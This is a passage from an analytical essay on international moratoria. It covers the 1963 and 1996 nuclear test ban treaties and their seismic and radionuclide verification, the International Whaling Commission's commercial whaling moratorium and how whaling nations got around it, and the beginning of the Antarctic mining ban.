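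The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October 1963. The Joint Chiefs had agreed to support it on four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union cheated, and better monitoring. The third condition was a response to the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961. A country that can restart quickly loses less when a rival resumes testing, so it has less reason to resume first. But Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and supported the ban, thought Kennedy had paid "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

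### Testing after 1963

Testing did not slow down after the treaty. Governments carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year, and more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, or about fifty a year. The later figure includes France, China and India as well as the three original parties, so it overstates the increase somewhat, but the programmes clearly continued underground. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, which still allowed bombs many times the size of those debated in the 1960 negotiations.

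The three parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, and by the end of 1963, 113 other states had signed the treaty. France refused because it still wanted atmospheric tests to perfect its arsenal, and China because it had yet to build one. China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Both countries went on testing in the atmosphere, and China carried out the last atmospheric test by any country in 1980. Fallout had risen significantly around the world in the spring of 1962, after Soviet and American tests resumed, and some scientists had called for protective measures for milk. Richards and Zavales judge that it fell greatly after the treaty despite the French and Chinese tests, as one would expect once the countries with by far the largest programmes stopped adding to it.

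Kennedy had also hoped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the treaty did little to achieve this. He feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and China worried him most. He told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev on joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Some of Kennedy's advisers had pointed out that a new nuclear power could develop its weapons by testing underground, but they still thought the treaty was worth trying.

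People who call the treaty a success usually mean that it ended a real harm, and their case is good. The fallout was dangerous, and the three governments with the largest programmes stopped causing it without inspectors. Critics reply that the treaty lasted because it restricted the weapons programmes so little. Burr and Montford accept both points, describing the treaty as a significant success for public health that also helped the superpowers' arms development by making underground testing routine.

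The two claims are compatible, since one concerns what the treaty achieved and the other why it lasted. The evidence for the second is strong but not conclusive. The Joint Chiefs made underground testing a condition of their support, and so did Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The comprehensive pause had also broken down in less than three years. But other conditions had changed between 1958 and 1963. Both superpowers had just completed very large series of tests, and American strategy was moving from massive retaliation to strikes on Soviet weapons, for which very large warheads were less useful. The missile crisis had frightened both sides. And permission to test underground cannot have attracted Khrushchev to the treaty, at least at first. The Soviet Union had carried out its first underground test only in October 1961, well after the United States, and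 he had opposed a partial ban until the late spring of 1963 because it would let such testing continue.

Allowing underground tests probably removed any pressing reason to withdraw from the treaty, since both superpowers could keep developing new warheads. It also removed much of the public pressure that had led to the treaty, because underground tests did not contaminate milk with strontium. The three powers returned to talks on a full ban in 1977, but the United States declined to resume them in 1982. Serious negotiations began again only in 1994 and led to the comprehensive treaty of 1996.

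## Nuclear testing since the 1996 comprehensive ban

The nuclear powers stopped testing one at a time, before they had agreed on a treaty. The end of the Cold War had reduced their need for new weapons. Protests grew in the Soviet Union after a badly run test leaked radiation in 1989, and Herzog and Parson credit the protesters with the 1991 decisions to close the main test site and announce a moratorium. Russian officials date the moratorium to 1990, the year of the last Soviet test. France followed in 1992, under pressure from its own protesters and a rising Green Party. The French example influenced the US Congress, which later that year halted American tests until at least July 1993. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too.

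President Clinton then extended the halt until a comprehensive test ban treaty entered into force. None has yet, and the suspension, which Congress first planned for about a year, has lasted more than thirty years.

Herzog and Parson think the moratoria helped the negotiators by signalling good faith and showing that a country could stop testing without harm. They are probably right, but the same change in circumstances made both the moratoria and the treaty easy, so it is hard to isolate the moratoria's own effect. China joined only after finishing its own series of tests in July 1996, a few weeks before the treaty was ready.

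In June 1995, halfway through the test-ban talks, the new French president, Jacques Chirac, ended France's moratorium by announcing a last series of eight nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Protests and boycotts followed in many countries, and France stopped after six tests, in January 1996. Herzog and Parson cite the outcry as evidence that breaking a moratorium harms governments politically. It did harm France, but Chirac had said from the start that the series would be short and that France would sign the treaty afterwards. French weapons designers also wanted the results to improve the simulations that would replace testing. The protests may have shortened the series without changing much about its outcome.

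### The rule of forty-four

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans its parties from carrying out nuclear explosions of any size, for weapons or for peaceful purposes, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had not banned. India blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Clinton signed it two weeks later (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on six months' notice, under a clause that Peace and Health Blog (2026) quotes and that closely follows the wording of the 1963 treaty.

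Article XIV has kept the treaty from taking effect, because it requires all 44 named states to ratify first, followed by a 180-day wait. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, these states are the members of the disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Russia, China and the United Kingdom had insisted on a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes but had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Basing the list on reactors did this without calling any country a nuclear-weapon state. India saw the rule as coercion and blocked the text partly for that reason.

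The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in it ratify, so any one of them can block it. By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, but the 179 included only 35 of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States.

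Ratification in the United States needs 67 votes in the Senate, and the treaty got 48 in 1999. Opponents doubted that the country could keep its warheads reliable without testing them and that anyone could detect small foreign tests. The first Trump administration later said it would not seek ratification.

The treaty therefore has little legal force. Robert Floyd, who heads the preparatory body for the treaty's future organisation, the CTBTO, argues in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) that every signatory has accepted the treaty's purpose of ending nuclear tests. But until the treaty enters into force, nobody can demand an inspection, and Kommersant points out that states have no legal duty to share data from monitoring stations on their territory.

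### Why testing stopped anyway

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and, by the usual count, ten since: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China have announced none since 1996.

Weapons laboratories now do some of what nuclear tests did by other means. To find out whether aging warheads still work, engineers take samples apart, run computer simulations that they check against the records of past tests, and use powerful lasers to recreate some of the conditions of an explosion. They also carry out subcritical experiments, which squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Herzog and Parson suggest that this work, known as stockpile stewardship, may have reduced the desire to test. Critics say it breaks the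 spirit of the treaty, and some dispute whether the treaty allows it.

Stockpile stewardship plays much the same role under the moratoria as underground testing did under the 1963 treaty, but it is a weaker substitute. An underground test can prove a new design, while simulations are most reliable for designs close to those already tested. The major powers gave up more in the 1990s than in 1963, which suggests that they also wanted less from testing.

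The substitute for testing works best for countries with the most data from past tests. The United States carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, and China only about 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. In 1961, Soviet negotiators complained about the same American advantage.

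China has not resumed testing as the Soviet Union once did, perhaps partly because the United States would then test too. The United States began a programme in 2002 to shorten the time it needs to resume, and it has reserved the right to test if a warhead critical to its deterrent develops a fault. A Chinese test would give it a reason to do so, and it has far more testing experience to build on. China would learn from its own tests, but its strongest rival would no longer be holding back. How Chinese officials weigh these considerations is unclear, but China has kept to the moratorium while expanding its arsenal.

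Reputation also discourages testing. Simon Cleobury argues in a piece published by RSIS that revoking a testing moratorium now damages a government's reputation much more than it once did, because three decades of restraint have become an international norm. North Korea's tests brought worldwide condemnation and UN sanctions, and the other nuclear states kept their moratoria throughout. This is weaker evidence for the norm than it appears. North Korea had an untried weapon and a strong military reason to test, and condemnation did not stop it. India and Pakistan also tested first and announced moratoria afterwards. The states that have held back longest had already learned most of what they needed from testing, though the norm may still have kept them from resuming tests for a smaller advantage.

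### Twenty years of preparation

The designers of the 1996 monitoring system had far longer to prepare than the scientists who met in Geneva in 1958. In 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, at Sweden's suggestion, set up a Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. The group was asked to work out how countries could pool seismic data, and it left the question of whether to ban tests to the diplomats. Governments were therefore able to let the group continue its work even when talks on a ban stopped in the 1980s.

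The group learned by running trials. In 1984, stations in several dozen countries exchanged brief measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, over the network that weather services use. In a second trial, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings of the waves. In a third, which began in 1995, a core of stations sent data continuously to a centre near Washington and a larger set supplied recordings on request, an arrangement the treaty's seismic network still uses.

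Daley takes the group's work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. He adds that the work took two decades and relied on existing arms control institutions. The group also did little to bring about the agreement. Its methods were well advanced by the mid-1980s, but negotiators took them up only after the Cold War had ended. Because of its work, governments did not have to repeat the 1959 argument over whether the instruments worked when they did want a ban.

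### The International Monitoring System

Engineers have been building the treaty's International Monitoring System since 1997. The plan provides for 321 stations, which use four monitoring methods, and 16 laboratories. Floyd told Chernenko, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that more than 90 per cent of these 337 facilities are ready.

| Method | Planned stations | What the stations detect |
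|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground, chiefly from underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched pressure waves in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at half the stations, radioactive xenon gas |

Underground tests take the most instruments to identify, as they did in 1958. Seismometers can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear, because chemical explosions send out the same kinds of wave. Only radioactive material can confirm that. An underground test may trap all its radioactive dust, but xenon does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks, so the treaty's designers included detectors for it.

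The monitoring stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with all 188 signatories. Each government then decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and brought the last of them into service in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty.

How small a test can the network catch? For hard rock like that of the main Soviet site, the formula relating magnitude to yield is, again,

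m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The formula gives magnitude 4.45 for a one-kiloton test (*Y* = 1). At the Nevada site the same bomb would register about 3.9. A hundred-ton test in hard rock gives 3.7, as would a one-kiloton bomb in a cavity that reduced its apparent yield tenfold. A ten-ton test gives about 2.95. Small earthquakes and mining blasts are common at these magnitudes, and the formula is less certain there because seismologists derived it from larger explosions.

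North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, put the system to work. The network was little more than half built, but over twenty of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, at a magnitude of about 4.1. Turning the formula round gives

log₁₀ *Y* = (4.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −0.47

and a yield of about 0.34 kilotons. The Nevada formula would have given 1.7 kilotons, five times as much, so an estimate depends heavily on knowing the rock. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect four kilotons, which would have registered about 4.9. The weapon had probably worked badly.

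The seismic evidence could not prove that the explosion was nuclear. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris two days later, and the US director of national intelligence then confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. About two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, roughly 7,000 kilometres away, detected xenon that scientists traced to North Korea by modelling the winds.

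This was a strong result for an unfinished network, but detection was easier because North Korea announced the explosion and did not try to disguise it. A state trying to hide a test of the same size would choose its rock carefully, seal the tunnel better and perhaps dig a cavity. North Korea's later, larger explosions were also easier to detect. The network measured the last of them, in 2017, at a magnitude of about 6.1, which the formula converts to roughly 160 kilotons.

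### Accusations about very small tests

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. A country could therefore break the rule with an explosion too weak for distant seismometers to identify. Russia has long faced criticism over low-yield experiments that it considers lawful. In early 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its old Lop Nur test site in June 2020.

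Both countries deny testing. No independent source has confirmed the accusation, and data on the 2020 event from the monitoring system and other civilian networks are inconclusive. The instruments could have recorded a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and has long campaigned for the treaty, accepts that China might have tested.

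On-site inspection was meant for doubts of this kind. The CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve a party's request for an inspection (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Approval takes 30 of 51 votes, and no member has a veto like the one the Soviet Union wanted in 1958. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres. In October 2026, about 250 experts, including Russians, began rehearsing such a search in the Namibian desert. The organisers hid clues, and other participants played the suspected state and its accusers.

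No one can order an on-site inspection of China's Lop Nur test site under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty has not entered into force. Nine required ratifications are missing, including those of China and the United States, which has accused China of testing there.

Some proposals would not need the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), suggested that the United States, Russia and China monitor one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors to confirm that no chain reaction took place. Disarmament groups had asked for something similar in 2005, and some governments had called it premature. Hruby's proposal would give each country direct evidence about the activity in dispute, but it would also bring a rival's specialists close to weapons work, and the obstacle Coe and Vaynman describe could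 stop it.

The United States is also trying to improve what it can detect from a distance. On 30 September 2026 it set off a chemical explosive underground in Nevada, and NNSA (2026) reported that the experiment increased the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. Better American instruments may help Washington reach its own conclusions, but they will do less to persuade other governments, which would have to trust an accuser's interpretation of its own data.

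### The threat to resume

At the end of October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some observers thought Trump meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify the order, and Trump has since repeated the claim that Russia and China test in secret.

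President Putin replied in November 2025 that Russia would test if the United States did, and the Russian authorities told the defence ministry and the state nuclear company to prepare the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya in case it was needed. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia was still observing its moratorium. Kimball said the same month that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options. Floyd has warned in Kommersant of a "domino effect" if any major power tests, with some states resuming tests and others testing for the first time.

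Each government thus presents its own testing as a response to someone else's. Conditional promises like these can hold for a long time because no government wants to be the first to test, but they depend on agreement about whether anyone has tested. In 1961 there was no doubt, because Moscow announced on the radio that it would resume testing. After a disputed event too small for the network to identify, one government could test and claim that it was only following, while its rivals saw it as the first to break the moratorium. Cleobury reports wide support for a joint statement in which the five powers would renew their moratoria and promise not to be the first to resume testing. Such a promise would discourage open tests, but it would not settle what happened at Lop Nur.

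## The moratorium on commercial whaling

Unlike the 1996 test ban, the moratorium on commercial whaling has legal force. It took effect in 1986, but Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted whales since then in ways the whaling treaty permits. Whaling nations wrote that treaty to manage their own industry.

By the middle of the twentieth century, overhunting had badly depleted most commercial whale stocks. In 1946 fifteen whaling nations signed a convention that set up the International Whaling Commission to limit catches so that the industry could last. Through the 1960s the commission ignored its Scientific Committee and set limits too high for the whales to sustain. Whalers killed about 703,000 whales in that decade, the industry's peak, according to estimates from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The commission closed the hunt in stages, protecting blue and humpback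 whales everywhere in 1966 and fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere in 1976. In 1979 it barred factory ships, which process whales at sea, from hunting anything but minke whales, one of the smallest species hunted commercially.

### The voting rules

The commission's binding rules are in the Schedule, an annex to the convention that covers protected species, seasons and catch limits. Each member government has one vote, according to the convention text on the US government site govinfo. A simple majority settles most questions, but changing the Schedule requires the support of three-quarters of the members voting, not counting abstentions.

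A government that loses such a vote can opt out by objecting. An amendment takes effect after ninety days unless a government objects, in which case the others get a further ninety days to object too, so that a whaling nation can respond when a competitor opts out. The amendment then binds every government except the objectors, who stay exempt until they withdraw their objections. In 1951 Australia objected to a rule on sperm whales, and the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* announced that the rule would be delayed another ninety days while the year's other changes went ahead. Under this procedure, no whaling nation could be made to give up its catch without its consent.

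The whaling convention let any government join the International Whaling Commission, whether or not its country had ever hunted whales. In 1972 the United States, once a major whaling nation, outlawed trade in whale products, and a UN conference on the environment recommended a ten-year moratorium, which the commission did not adopt. Over the next decade, governments that opposed whaling joined the commission, and the United States and Australia led the campaign for a halt. In 1982 its 37 members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions.

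The moratorium passed narrowly, with 25 votes in favour when it needed 24, three-quarters of the 32 votes cast for or against. If two of the five abstainers had voted against it, the share in favour would have been 25 out of 34, or 73.5 per cent, and it would have failed.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* adds paragraph 10(e), under which commercial catch limits for all stocks "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts "and thereafter". Whaling companies had more than three years to wind down before the limits took effect. Indigenous peoples who hunt whales for food, such as those in Greenland and Alaska, kept separate limits. Herzog and Parson report that the decision was motivated by fear of extinction, uncertainty about how many whales there were, and concern about how they were killed.

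### A review date and no end date

The same paragraph required the commission to assess, by 1990 at the latest, how the moratorium had affected whale stocks and to "consider modification of this provision". It set no end date for the moratorium, so the zero limit stays until three-quarters of the members vote for another number. This voting rule had made the moratorium hard to adopt, and it now makes it hard to lift. The commission has 89 members in 2026. If all of them voted, resuming commercial whaling would take 67 votes, and 23 governments could prevent it.

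If the 1982 decision had set the limit to expire in 1990 unless members renewed it, opponents of whaling would have needed three-quarters of the votes a second time. A few whaling nations and their allies could then have ended the moratorium by voting against renewal.

The Scientific Committee's assessment found that hunters could safely take limited numbers of whales from some stocks. Members declined to lift the halt until the commission had new procedures to ensure that whalers kept to their limits. The whaling states were furious, and the committee's chairman resigned. The commission later accepted the scientists' method for calculating safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure. But the International Whaling Commission (1999) reported that it would not consider a catch limit above zero until members had settled several other matters, including a system of inspectors and observers.

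An undated paper by the International Whaling Commission describes a package that negotiators drew up to do this. It included national DNA registers of whale meat, a committee to review compliance, and a division of the costs between the whaling nations and everyone else. Once members agreed on the package, the commission would lift paragraph 10(e), provided that all whaling then took place under the new scheme. Hunting for research, though, would be subject only to a voluntary code. Members never adopted the package. A second attempt in 2010, a plan for an interim period of agreed catches, also failed. The International Whaling Commission (2010) reported that consensus had proved particularly difficult on the size of the catches and on whether countries could trade the meat.

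Smaller requests also failed. Japan asked year after year for an interim allowance of 50 minke whales for its coastal whaling towns, and the International Whaling Commission (2000) recorded another refusal.

Some members would have voted against any catch, however good the inspection, and the unfinished scheme gave them a convenient reason to wait. The demand for inspectors was still reasonable, because one member had once cheated on an enormous scale.

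### Checking the catch

For more than two decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed protected whales in large numbers and sent the commission false catch figures. They did so even though whaling should be easy to monitor, since factory ships are large, stay at sea for months, and have owners who must sell the catch. The fleets carried only Soviet inspectors, worked far from other countries' coasts, and belonged to a state that could keep its employees quiet. The full extent of the fraud became known only in the 1990s, when Russian biologists published the real figures, at about the same time as Russia admitted to dumping radioactive waste at sea.

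The remedy was to put foreign observers on the ships. The 1946 convention allows the commission to set methods of inspection (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*), and whaling nations began to exchange observers in the 1970s. Observers on a factory ship can count the whales brought aboard and identify their species, but they learn little that would help their own countries in a war. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspection exposes military secrets, therefore hardly arises. The whaling nations still took a quarter of a century to accept observers, because some of them did not want an accurate count.

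In the 1990s geneticists bought whale meat in Japanese markets, compared its DNA with samples from known species, and found meat from protected whales. Such a match identifies the species but not when the whale died, so the meat might have come from an old frozen stock. Officials can solve most of this problem by keeping a register with a DNA profile of every whale that hunters land legally. Meat that matches none of the profiles came from somewhere else. The package that members never adopted would have put such registers under international oversight.

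The International Whaling Commission's *List of catches since the moratorium came into place*, which runs to 2018, sorts every reported whale by country, year and legal basis. Of 56,809 whales, it classes only 145 as illegal catches by members, 144 of them South Korean. The list excludes unreported catches, however, and the falsified Soviet returns of the 1950s also looked orderly. Still, nearly all known whaling since 1986 has been open, because the convention gave governments that wanted to continue ways to do so without cheating.

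### Objections and American pressure

Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected to the zero limit, so it did not bind them. In the first Antarctic season after it took effect, Japanese and Soviet ships killed 4,969 minke whales.

The United States could not override an objection by vote, but it controlled rich fishing grounds off its own coasts. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the US government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half if it certified that the country was undermining the commission. Japan fished there on a large scale, and those catches were worth far more to it than its whales. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* reports that Japan withdrew its objection after the United States said it would revoke this access. Peru also withdrew its objection.

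The American threat over fishing rights changed Japan's legal position more than its intentions. Japan's last commercial fleet took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in 1986/87. The next season a Japanese fleet took 273 there under research permits. That 86 per cent fall was a large result for a threat over fishing rights, but Japan had kept its ships, crews and market. The United States also lost leverage as American boats took over the fishing grounds and Japan had less access left to lose.

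Norway kept its objection but stopped commercial hunting after the 1987 season, under similar pressure. It caught a few whales for research and resumed the commercial hunt in 1993. It hunts under its objection to the zero limit and a 1985 objection to a decision that classed its main stock of minke whales as protected (International Whaling Commission, 1998). The United States seems to have lost interest in punishing an ally over minke whales. The Animal Welfare Institute, an American group that opposes whaling, complains that governments have taken only token diplomatic measures against Norway since 2001 while continuing to criticise Japan.

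The Soviet Union never withdrew its objection, but it stopped commercial whaling after the 1986/87 season. Russia could still claim the exemption and has not used it.

### Research permits and the court case

Article VIII of the convention lets a government license its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many they may take. The Scientific Committee may comment on the plan, but the commission cannot veto it, and the whalers may sell the meat. Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, used this exception to take 362 whales between 1986 and 1989.

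Japan used the exemption for scientific whaling for three decades. Its research catch rose from 273 whales in 1987/88 to a peak of 1,243 in 2005, counting the Antarctic season that began that year, and totalled 17,637 between 1987 and 2019, according to Statista. Japanese officials defended the programmes as the way to collect the data on stocks that the commission said it needed. Critics pointed out that the meat was sold and that it was hard to justify killing so many whales for research. Activists' ships harassed the Antarctic fleet, and its catch fell to 103 by 2012/13.

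Australia took the matter to the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not count as whaling for scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke the permits. By then the programme had killed 3,912 whales in nine seasons. Japan obeyed and caught none in the Antarctic in 2014/15. But the ruling applied only to that programme and left the research exception in place, so Japan designed a new one, which caught between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of the next four Antarctic seasons.

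The International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment bound Japan and reduced its catch, which no vote in the International Whaling Commission had done since 1982. The reduction lasted only until Japan reworded its permits, because the Japanese government wanted whaling to continue and still had the right to issue them.

### Leaving and rejoining

Iceland did not object to the moratorium within the ninety days allowed in 1982. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), claiming an exemption. Other members dispute whether a state can do this, and the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling*, records objections to Iceland's reservation. Iceland began commercial whaling under the reservation in 2006.

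A second treaty, on trade in endangered species, bans international commerce in whale products, but all three whaling countries have reservations to it as well, so they may trade whale meat with one another. The Animal Welfare Institute reports that Iceland resumed large shipments to Japan in 2008, which kept Icelandic whaling going when few Icelanders ate whale meat.

Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Outside the convention it could no longer rely on the research exception, and it gave up hunting in the Antarctic. Japan's departure, which many people had feared would destroy the moratorium, ended the hunt that had caused the most conflict.

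### The catch before and after

Counts for the years before 1986 depend on what governments reported. Norway took about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Animal Welfare Institute. The commission's limits for the 1982/83 season and 1983 totaled roughly 10,000 whales, excluding Norway's hunt, and 7,072 of those were Southern Hemisphere minke whales. The figures below cover commercial and research whaling but not hunting by indigenous peoples.

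| Country | 1985/86 and 1986 | Yearly average, 1990s | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2,769 | 425 | 640 | Up to 412 authorised |
| Norway | 379 | 293 | 454 | 418 |
| Iceland | 116 | 0 | 152 | 80 by 9 September |

The first three columns come from the commission's list. The whalers' total catch fell from about 6,300 whales in the first seasons to about 720 a year in the 1990s, then rose to about 1,250 in 2018 as Japan expanded its research and Iceland returned. The industry had already shrunk considerably before the moratorium. It had killed some 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, and the decline from that level was mostly due to the collapse of the stocks and bans on hunting particular species.

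Commercial whaling killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century and reduced many populations by up to 90 per cent, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Numbers have since risen slowly and unevenly. The commission gave both humpbacks and blue whales full protection in 1966. Humpbacks have recovered strongly in several oceans, but blue whales are still endangered, even though whalers have reported catching none since the moratorium, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. Fin whales, Iceland's main quarry, are classed as vulnerable.

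### The position in 2026

The commission met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have been a step toward resuming commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day. A resolution would not have changed the Schedule. Opponents of whaling failed to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, as they had at several earlier meetings. Creating a sanctuary, like lifting the moratorium, requires three-quarters of the votes, so for decades neither side has been able to overcome the other's opposition.

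Opponents of whaling recruited new members in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Japan did so later. In 2024, the commissioner for Antigua and Barbuda, which has never hunted whales commercially, was asked about a possible trade of votes for aid. The commissioner cited more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" (OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a press release from groups that oppose whaling, reports the exchange.) Recruitment can win a simple majority, but three-quarters of the 89 members is still far off.

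Demand now limits the hunt more than the law does. Norway raised its quota for 2026 to 1,641 minke whales, mostly by carrying over unused quota (IceNews, *Norway faces concerns as whaling quota increases for 2026*, 2026). Norwegian whalers stopped for the year after killing 418, about a quarter of what they were allowed (Rhein-Zeitung, *Walfang in Europa*, 2026). Only 1–2% of Norwegians eat whale regularly. Japan's consumption of whale meat has fallen from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to about 5,000 now.

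Iceland's last whaling company cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand was weak, but resumed whaling in June 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest*, 2026). The Icelandic government, which has a majority in parliament, plans to propose a permanent ban in February 2027. If it passes, only Norway and Japan will still hunt whales commercially (The Straits Times, *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026).

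### Conservation success or broken promise

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several great whale species and letting some populations recover. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because by 1982 the commission's Schedule already protected blue, humpback and right whales everywhere and set the catch limits for sei and fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere at zero. On paper, the moratorium extended protection mostly to minke and Bryde's whales, along with some fin and sei whales in the North Atlantic.

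A better argument for the moratorium rests on enforcement. Soviet fleets killed protected whales during a legal hunt, which gave their ships a reason to be at sea and let them log a dead humpback as another species. A ban on particular species therefore needs someone honest on every ship. After the commercial fleets left the Antarctic, anyone who found a factory ship there knew whose it was and why it was there. The moratorium probably protected the rarest whales by ending the legal hunting that could hide illegal kills, although nobody knows how many more would have died without it.

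Whaling governments complain instead that the commission added conditions after its scientists had reported and devised a safe method for setting catch limits. The convention and paragraph 10(e) both tie those limits to scientific advice. Meanwhile, the reasons for the moratorium shifted. At the 2026 meeting, a British minister called commercial whaling an "unnecessarily cruel practice" (Defra, *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*), an objection that data on whale stocks cannot resolve. In Japan's view, the review clause had been a false promise to get whaling countries to accept the moratorium.

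The complaint is partly fair. Members promised only to consider other limits, and concern about cruelty had been among the reasons for the vote from the start, so they did not strictly break their word. But a government that read the clause in 1982 could reasonably have expected evidence to influence members' decisions, and for a large bloc of them it did not.

It is less clear that the disappointment drove the whalers out, or that their leaving did much harm. Norway and Japan had objected to the moratorium in 1982, eight years before the assessment came due. Iceland left after the refusal, and Japan eventually did too, but Japan has authorised smaller catches since leaving than it took as a member. Both countries' whaling was running out of customers by the time they left. Leaving would have done more harm in 1986, when the market was stronger, but it was mostly the American threat of fishery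 sanctions that prevented it then.

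## The ban on mining in Antarctica

No one has ever mined Antarctica, so the states that banned mining there, unlike the whaling commission, did not have to shut down anyone's business. They still took fifteen years to agree, and for most of that time they were negotiating a treaty that would have allowed mining.

The states that drew up the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left minerals out because they thought the subject controversial and premature. In the 1970s new discoveries and better technology drew companies' attention to the region, but the companies were reluctant to invest because no legal system could give them a secure right to what they found. The British, Argentine and Chilean territorial claims overlapped, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised no country's claim. In 1976, according to Herzog and Parson, the treaty's members agreed to negotiate rules for mining and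 to refrain voluntarily from exploring for minerals or extracting them until they had such rules. The pause removed the temptation to stake out deposits during the talks.

### The convention of 1988

The talks led to the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which the members adopted unanimously in June 1988. The convention would have allowed a mining project only if it was outside designated protected areas, had undergone a rigorous environmental assessment, and was judged by consensus to pose no significant environmental harm. Because a single objector can block consensus, the convention might have permitted very little mining.

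Environmental groups opposed the convention anyway and wanted to make Antarctica a "world park" without mining. James Barnes, an American lawyer and the founding chair of the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), feared that the convention was a cover for destructive extraction, as Walters (2023) reports in *‘All’ governments ‘know’ Russia is ‘violating’ iconic Antarctic mining ban*. In 1989 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting the park. More importantly, Australia and France announced that they would not ratify the convention. Either refusal would have been enough to block it, because it could enter into force only if every state with a territorial claim joined, and both countries had claims.

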